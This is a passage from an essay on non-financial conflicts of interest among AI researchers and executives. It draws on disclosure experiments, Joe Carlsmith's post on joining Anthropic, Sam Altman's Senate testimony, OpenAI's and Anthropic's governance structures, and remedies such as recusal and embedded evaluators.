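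In an invented example, an adviser believes that the jar holds $15. If the listener doesn't know about his incentive, he says $18 and she believes him. If she does know, he says $23, and she subtracts $3 to allow for the incentive, which leaves $20. The warning has moved her further from the truth, though she probably feels well protected.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser may exaggerate strategically, because he expects his listener to discount his advice, or he may feel that having warned her makes it morally acceptable to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both mechanisms in further experiments. The same line of research describes a social pressure on the listener. When a doctor discloses a financial interest in a drug trial, his patient may trust his advice less yet feel more pressure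 to follow it, because turning the trial down can now look like an accusation rather than just caution.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews this disagreement and reports the suggestion that feedback, penalties and social norms soften the harmful effects outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker are sceptical, because they think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a position of his own to defend. But *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, describes another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect, and also concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse. Deck and Tracy suggest that mandatory disclosure may be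 unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

These experiments used money and advisers who knew which answer would pay. A researcher who sincerely believes that her work makes AI safer has no plan to exaggerate, so the strategic explanation fits her poorly and moral licensing fits better. After telling an audience that she is "of course biased", she might feel free to argue her side and leave the audience to correct for her bias. One article in the medical literature calls this a "conflict confessional", where admitting a bias earns forgiveness for it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who declare a love of their work then give more slanted advice.

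### Joe Carlsmith's post on joining Anthropic

Public declarations of non-financial stakes by people in AI are often short, but Joe Carlsmith's is long and detailed. In November 2025, after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to explain why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He writes that AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He still thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

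He says that he could come to depend on his salary and that equity could make him reluctant to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He already owns shares in other companies whose value depends on AI. His remedy is to stay financially comfortable with losing the salary or the equity.

He says that the company may be something of an echo chamber and that people in general absorb the views around them. He takes some comfort from having published many of his main views before he joined, and he promises to stay in touch with people who think differently. But he won't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he may learn something from them. That is reasonable, but if his views do shift, he and everyone else will have to work out whether he learned something or only absorbed the views around him.

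He is most specific about public speech. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he will keep the communications staff informally updated on his plans. He still expects some social pressure. If he finds that he can't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

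Readers can check only some of these remedies. They can see whether he keeps publishing and whether he criticises his employer, but not his finances or whom he has lunch with. His older essays are probably the most useful check, because anyone who suspects drift can compare his later views with them. The post adds to this record by criticising particular Anthropic practices, such as its former use of secret non-disparagement agreements. But he doesn't say how large a change in his views would worry him, or who would tell him about it.

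The post says less about enjoyment. He expects to learn a great deal and admits that part of him is excited, while another part feels that humanity isn't ready for this work. The phrase "to be part of the action", quoted earlier among the attractions of frontier work, needs a correction because it comes from a footnote where he gives an example of a bad justification for building superintelligence. He doesn't claim that motive as his own.

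Many of the objections were about equity. When one reader asked why anyone in that job should take it, Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, but that he also cared about what the money could do for causes he might give to and for his own freedom and family. He said he would accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it. He added that refusing it wouldn't remove the financial pressure, because he might still be afraid of losing his salary.

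An Anthropic employee said he didn't notice his equity affecting him when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. Another reader replied, much as Pronin would, that not noticing an influence is poor evidence that there isn't one. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably doubt him. In a couple of lines, he then listed pressures he thought did affect him, including his social environment, a stable, high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. Nearly all of these are non-financial. He could be right that they matter more than his equity, but he was relying on introspection for that too.

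Another reader recalled an argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something probably distorts your thinking more than equity does. He concluded that people at the companies should refuse equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with their colleagues' influence, rather than use the argument as an excuse to keep the equity. He thought pessimists about AI needed such a plan too.

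The harshest critic said that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of contorting his reasoning to defend a job he already knew to be wrong. Nothing in the post establishes this allegation about his motives. A defender replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently, and disclaimed any personal stake of his own, which is another declaration that readers have to take on trust. Carlsmith's candour evidently made him easier to criticise. The critic found most of his material in objections that Carlsmith had stated himself, and would have had less to quote from a shorter announcement.

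### A disclosure for the researcher without equity

On a standard form, the hypothetical safety researcher could truthfully write "none" under every financial heading. Suppose a minister has asked her whether the government should stop frontier training for two years. A general statement that she cares about her work and has friends in the industry would add almost nothing to her job title. She could write something like this instead, with details invented for the example:

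> I work on safety at a company that trains frontier models. I own no shares in it and could earn the same salary elsewhere. If training stopped, I would lose my current project, which needs unreleased models and which I enjoy more than any other work I have done. I have spent six years on one method for inspecting models and have said in eleven public talks that it will work. A halt would delay the best test of it. Four of my five closest friends work for the company. Two of them have read this advice, and neither asked me to change it. I attend the meetings that decide on releases. If I publicly supported a halt, I would probably lose my place, but I would also get attention from journalists, which I would enjoy. When I joined, I thought that frontier work did slightly more harm than good. I changed my mind in my second year, mainly because the company held back a model that had failed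 a test. I would change it back if the company released a model before my team had finished testing it.

Nearly all of these statements are facts or predictions, so she doesn't have to judge how biased she is. They also cover only what is relevant to this decision. The literature review describes a proposal that people should declare an interest only if it is pertinent, substantial and unlikely to change. By that standard, she can leave out her religion and her friends' names.

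From this, the minister's staff can see that most of her stakes favour continuing, so they should give more weight to her advice if she recommends a halt, with some allowance for the journalists. They can ask for details of the failed test, since it is the main reason she gives for changing her mind, and find out whether someone outside the company found it equally convincing. They can look up her talks. They also know they need a second opinion from someone who understands the models but has no project that depends on them and has different friends. In a year or two they can check whether the company released a model early and whether she did what she said she would.

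They still can't work out how far to discount her advice. In the last section's example, listeners assumed a 60% chance that she would call harmful work helpful, and so raised their estimate from 50% to 60%. They should raise it to 75% if the true figure is 30%, but only to about 53% if it is 80%. They can't learn the true figure from her disclosure, though they couldn't learn it from a statement that she owned 4,000 shares either.

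Her frankness may also count against her. If a colleague with the same job leaves the non-financial section blank, a busy official could easily conclude that he is the more independent adviser. Yet the official could infer from the colleague's job title much of what he left out, since he works on the same unreleased models and presumably has friends at work.

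## Why they are harder to correct for, and what has been tried

If the researcher's stake were shares, the minister could insist that she sell them before advising him, or he could ask someone who owns none. He wouldn't need to know how far to discount her advice. These remedies are much harder to apply to someone who loves her work, or whose friends all do the same work.

### Equivalents of a sale and a blind trust

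| Remedy for a shareholding | Love of the work | Membership of a community | Status and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Leave the job, and probably miss it | Lose touch with friends, over years | Retire from public life |
| Blind trust | Judge results without knowing which method is her own | Judge papers without knowing who wrote them | Give an opinion anonymously |
| Cap | Limit the years anyone spends in the post | Limit how many people from one group sit on a panel | Limit terms of office |
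| Recusal | Step out of every decision about frontier work | Step out of decisions about friends' projects | Step out of decisions about her own position |
| Independent decider | Someone who understands the models but doesn't want to work on them | Someone from another field | Someone who doesn't need the company's goodwill |

Selling shares works well because it ends a shareholder's financial stake immediately without reducing what they know. A researcher who resigns gives up her project but may hope to get it back, and most of her friends may still work at the company. Meanwhile, her knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date, so by the time she no longer cares about the work, she may know too little to give useful advice on it.

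In a blind trust, a manager trades on the owner's behalf without telling her what he buys, so she eventually can't tell which of her decisions would enrich her. The researcher can do something similar for small questions. When she compares her own method for detecting deception with a rival one, a colleague could remove the labels until she has judged the results. But nobody can hide from her that a halt to frontier training would end her project.

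Anonymity does more to reduce the influence of status, because an expert who votes in a secret ballot has no reason to expect praise or mockery for the vote. It may work less well in a small field, where people recognise one another's arguments. It also prevents anyone from checking a forecaster's record unless somebody keeps a list of who made each forecast.

Caps are a weak correction even for financial stakes. When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, but until their stake approached that limit, they gained as much from each rise in its value as they would have without a cap. Similarly, limiting how long a researcher can stay in a post doesn't make the work less enjoyable while she is there.

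That leaves recusal and an independent decider, which usually mean excluding the person. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues note that most non-financial interests can only be removed this way, and that critics call exclusion unfair and potentially damaging to diversity. Exclusion also removes expertise. A hospital can find another surgeon to review a paper on hips, but few people know how to train a state-of-the-art model, so a panel that excludes everyone who enjoys doing it will have trouble finding members.

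### Sam Altman's testimony

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic (Hendrix, 2023). Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer new federal rules on AI. According to Fox News, Altman answered that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. When Kennedy pressed him about his pay, Altman said that he earned only enough for health insurance, had no equity in OpenAI and was "doing this because I love it". A month later, he said that he had "enough money" and that other "selfish" benefits motivated him (Robison, 2023).

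Altman was describing non-financial stakes, though his words don't show that they affected his advice to the senators. A chief executive who loves running an AI company has a stake in rules that let the company continue, even if he owns none of it. Listeners who heard only that he had no equity could easily have thought he had no stake in the rules.

Altman's answer about equity also needed a qualification. In 2023 OpenAI's website said that he held no equity directly but had a small indirect interest through a fund belonging to Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. His current holdings are harder to determine. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the current version of its page *Our structure* gives the holdings of its foundation and of Microsoft but not those of any individual. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Chang (2026) reported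 in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that the filing was likely to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's many personal investments. A published prospectus would have had to list what he and the other directors owned. But in September Altman put the sale on hold and said he wanted to put safety first, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*.

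### OpenAI's rules for directors

When OpenAI created its capped-profit company, its non-profit board stayed in control. Under the rules OpenAI (2019) published, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time. Only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision on payouts. These recusal rules are precise, but they cover only financial stakes.

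One outside director was Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, which had already disclosed his close ties to two OpenAI researchers. OpenAI's rule let him vote on everything as long as he held no stake in the company. The rule was written to protect the board's judgement but didn't account for these ties, though that doesn't mean they influenced any vote.

Reports of the rule have sometimes overstated it. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote that none of the directors could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. On its website, OpenAI said this only of its independent directors. The rule also didn't give the board enough power to make its decision hold. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how Altman was reinstated because of Microsoft, which supplied both money and computing power, and a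 workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace. Even directors with no financial interest in OpenAI therefore depended on an investor and employees who had one.

Since the 2025 restructuring, investors and employees have held ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI no longer describes any rule on what directors may own, though it calls every director of the OpenAI Foundation except Altman independent. The foundation controls the company and owned 26% of it, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. A director with no shares could still want the share price to rise, because the foundation would have more to give away. That motive might be generous, but it would still be a stake, and a rule about personal holdings wouldn't cover it.

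Under the new structure, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, sits on the foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The company also promised that a second director would move to the same position within a year. This arrangement gives the directors in it more distance from commercial decisions, though they still work closely with the people who make them.

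### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five "financially disinterested" trustees who would elect a growing share of the company's board, including a majority within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits.

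Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the Trust now elects the promised majority of its directors, four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, still describes the trustees as financially disinterested. By contrast, each of the company's seven co-founders held more than 240 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a holding that would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

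These documents include no screening of trustees for non-financial stakes. A trustee who enjoys the position needs the other trustees to think well of her if she is to stay another year. She might also like hearing about models before the public does, or be old friends with the people she is supposed to oversee. Paul Christiano, one of the initial trustees, once led a research team at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Few people know enough to do either job, so this isn't a criticism of him, but those few tend to have worked with one another.

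The Trust's power also has limits. From the start, large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the listing and supposed it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. The listing gave the co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people with the largest stakes, financial and otherwise, can overrule trustees who were chosen because they have no financial stake.

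Stock exchange rules screen for some ties besides money, including employment and family. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose candidates for a company's board, and executives and their close relatives don't count as independent. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls its board, an arrangement designed to keep money from controlling it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee for nominations and governance.

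### Partial recusal in medicine

An expert with a stake in a decision can still take part in some of it. Cochrane, an international network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, lets researchers review a subject on which they have run trials. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues explain that these researchers can do all the work except deciding whether their own study belongs in the review, extracting its data, assessing its risk of bias and grading the certainty of its evidence.

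An AI institute could easily copy Cochrane's rule. In a review of methods for inspecting models, the hypothetical safety researcher could search for studies and explain the technical parts while others judged the papers on her own method. But those others would be co-authors who have to keep working with her, and she could still be too hard on papers about rival methods. Nobody seems to have tested whether the rule makes Cochrane's reviews more accurate.

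The American College of Chest Physicians tried a broader version for a guideline on preventing and treating blood clots. *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt et al., 2010) describes the policy, which gave intellectual conflicts the same importance as financial ones. Writing a study or winning a grant that bore directly on a recommendation, for example, counted as an important intellectual conflict. A methodologist (a specialist in judging evidence) led each chapter and had to be free of such conflicts. Doctors with conflicts could help collect and interpret the evidence, but only panel members without them were supposed to decide what to recommend and how strongly.

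Neumann and colleagues (2013) interviewed participants about how the policy worked. Akl and colleagues (2014) examined the conflicts that panel members had declared and concluded that it had been important to consider intellectual conflicts as well as financial ones. Neither group could show that the policy improved the recommendations, since no second panel wrote the same guideline without it. The guideline did contain fewer strong recommendations than the previous edition, roughly as one would expect from less attached judges. But its editors had also become stricter about evidence, so the policy may not be the reason.

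Having outsiders judge the evidence would be harder in AI strategy than in medicine. Medical methodologists can judge a trial of blood thinners without specializing in blood, because researchers broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. They have no such agreement on how to judge the claim that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals safer. A government could still ask AI strategy researchers to give evidence and then leave the room while economists, historians and engineers from other industries decide. The decision would lose some technical knowledge, and the government would have to check that the outsiders had not already taken a side.

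### Considering the opposite

An expert who has to take part in a decision despite her stake in it can try to reason differently. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested two instructions in *Considering the Opposite*. They repeated the experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found fault with whichever study contradicted their view. Participants told to be as objective and unbiased as possible were about as biased as those given no special instruction. The researchers told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias.

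The difference makes sense if people don't notice their bias, because someone who already thinks she is being fair doesn't know what to change. The second instruction gives her something specific to do. Before filing a study that finds her method works, our researcher could imagine that the same study had found that it fails, and write down the objections she would then make. If she would have objected to the sample, she should raise that objection now, because it applies to the actual study too.

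This method works best with a single study whose result one can imagine reversed, and is harder to apply to a general impression built up over six years of meetings. The participants were also students whom an experimenter had just told what to do, whereas a researcher has to remember to do it on her own, when she least wants to. Considering more alternatives isn't always better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable, by asking people to list ways things could have turned out differently. Asking for many made the bias worse, apparently because people found the list hard to complete and concluded that the alternatives were unlikely. A researcher may therefore benefit more from considering one serious objection than from straining to list ten.

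### Answering to an audience

People also think better when they expect to explain themselves, but only under fairly narrow conditions, according to the review of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999). They reason more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached their conclusion than about what it is.

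People who are accountable to an audience tend to move towards its view when they know what it is. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to think up more reasons why they were right. Accountability can even make some errors worse, as when people who want to seem thorough give weight to irrelevant information.

Most people in AI explain themselves to audiences whose views they already know, usually after choosing a side. A researcher justifying her job to her manager knows what he would like to hear, as does a campaigner justifying a pause to other campaigners. The experiments suggest that the researcher should have written out her reasons before she accepted the job, for readers whose opinions she couldn't guess. A funder or employer could arrange this by choosing the readers and telling her their names only after she has finished writing. This would take some effort in a field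 where most of the experts have already said in public what they think.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024 by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, describes one between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. Most of the worried group were specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Over eight weeks, they discussed the subject, read one another's arguments and looked for questions that would reveal why they disagreed.

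The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end. The sceptics' median rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%, so the worried group's final estimate was still well over a hundred times as high.

The participants did discover what they mainly disagreed about, which was how quickly things would happen and how much proof an unusual claim needs. Both groups thought that very powerful AI was likely this century, and their estimates of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes other than extinction, were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The best short-term question they found was whether, by 2030, evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By their own forecasts, even learning the answer would close only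 about a twentieth of the gap.

People with very different starting assumptions can reason well and still end up far apart, so this result doesn't prove that the participants were defending their identities. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, so it was almost certain to find some who were hard to persuade. But the result should lower hopes that a few weeks of good discussion will offset years spent in one community. The lasting benefit may be the list of questions, because participants committed to answers that others can check.

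### Measures for company staff

People who take jobs at AI companies often expect to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, which can't be true of everybody. People who worry about being influenced have suggested keeping friends outside the company, living on much less than one's salary, and publishing the conditions under which one would leave. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on company staff, so the case for each rests on how well it fits the stake it is meant to counter.

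Living below one's salary is the easiest measure to carry out. A researcher who spends a third of her take-home pay saves two years of living costs every year, so after three years she could go six years without a job. She would no longer have to fear losing her income and would have time to look for other work she liked. But she would still lose her project if she left. The researcher without equity could have done all this and still had every stake on her list.

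Friends outside the company would ease her fear of isolation if she would still see them after resigning. They are less useful as critics unless they know the subject and disagree with her, and she can't tell them about unreleased models. They may also have stakes in what she concludes. If she replaces four close colleagues with four close friends in the movement for a pause, she will be under just as much pressure, now to support a pause.

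A condition for resigning works best if somebody else can tell whether it has been met. "If I stop believing that the company does good" is no use, because the job may affect that belief. The early-release condition in our researcher's disclosure is better. Some people suggest having a milder set of conditions for seriously reconsidering the job and a stricter set for resigning, which is sensible because few single events justify giving up a career. Carlsmith's promise to treat limits on his public writing as a strong reason to leave belongs in the milder set.

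The author of a promise can still reinterpret it. When OpenAI announced its cap on returns in 2019, it warned that it might update its structure as the world changed, and six years later it dropped the cap. It may have had good reasons, and our researcher might also have good reasons to revise her conditions. To make it harder to revise them for bad reasons, she could give the list to someone who has left the company and let him say publicly whether a condition has been met. She would then have to explain to an informed person why she was staying, though he may go easy on her if he is a friend.

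### Evaluators inside the companies

A company could also let in people who never worked for it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. In October, Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's registration document as confirming the commitment to evaluators but making the rest of Amodei's plan to slow down depend on the whole industry.

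At first, embedded evaluators, like the surgeon in EXCEL, would have inside knowledge without depending on the people they were judging. They could lose that independence fairly quickly. An evaluator who spends two years on site will probably make friends there, come to enjoy working on models that hardly anyone else can use, and perhaps hope for a job. If she thinks a harsh report would end the arrangement, she also has the familiar motive of staying quiet to preserve her future influence. If Kwak is right about cultural capture, bank regulators became closer to banks in much the same way.

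Factory inspections provide better evidence. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed almost 17,000 inspections of working conditions at suppliers to large companies. Inspectors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the inspection. They reported more when they had better training. Some factories may have improved between visits, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern fits the concern that evaluators become more lenient as they get to know those they evaluate.

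Other industries limit the problem by rotating people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and normally transfers them after seven years at most. American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to change every five years. Even five years would be a long time in AI, where new models come out every few months. With frequent changes, new evaluators would often have to learn the company's systems, but evaluators with overlapping terms could pass on what they know.

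If an independent body chose the evaluators, paid them and decided when they left, a company could not get rid of a critical one by declining to renew her contract. A colleague who never visits the company could read the raw findings and write a separate judgement, which the body would publish if it differed from the evaluator's. Evaluators might also have a stake in finding danger, because an alarming report would make them famous and show that they were needed, so the colleague would have to check for exaggeration as well as politeness.

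### Choosing the unpleasant option

Someone who takes all this seriously may start to distrust anything she likes. Suppose our researcher estimates that her present job does 12 units of good and that a dull post in government would do 10. If her enjoyment has added 1 unit to her estimate, the true figure is 11 and she should stay. If it has added 4, the true figure is 8 and she should go. Always choosing the dull post would lose 1 unit in the first case and gain 2 in the second, so it is a good policy only if she thinks the probability of the larger bias is above one third. This calculation also assumes that she would do the dull job as well as someone who liked it.

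People sometimes overcorrect. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) had students read arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable person. Students who weren't thinking carefully found the likeable person more persuasive, and a warning not to let their feelings about the speaker affect them removed the difference. Students who were thinking carefully showed no such bias without the warning, but when warned, they corrected anyway and favoured the unlikeable person.

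The AI safety community admires people who give up money or a good job for their beliefs, and a researcher who resigns from work she loves may enjoy that admiration. Her sacrifice is evidence that she is sincere, but listeners who prefer her advice because she gave up more may be rewarding whoever suffers most. She would do better to compare the two jobs as if a stranger with her skills were going to do one of them, and consider her own enjoyment only when she estimates how long she would stay in each.
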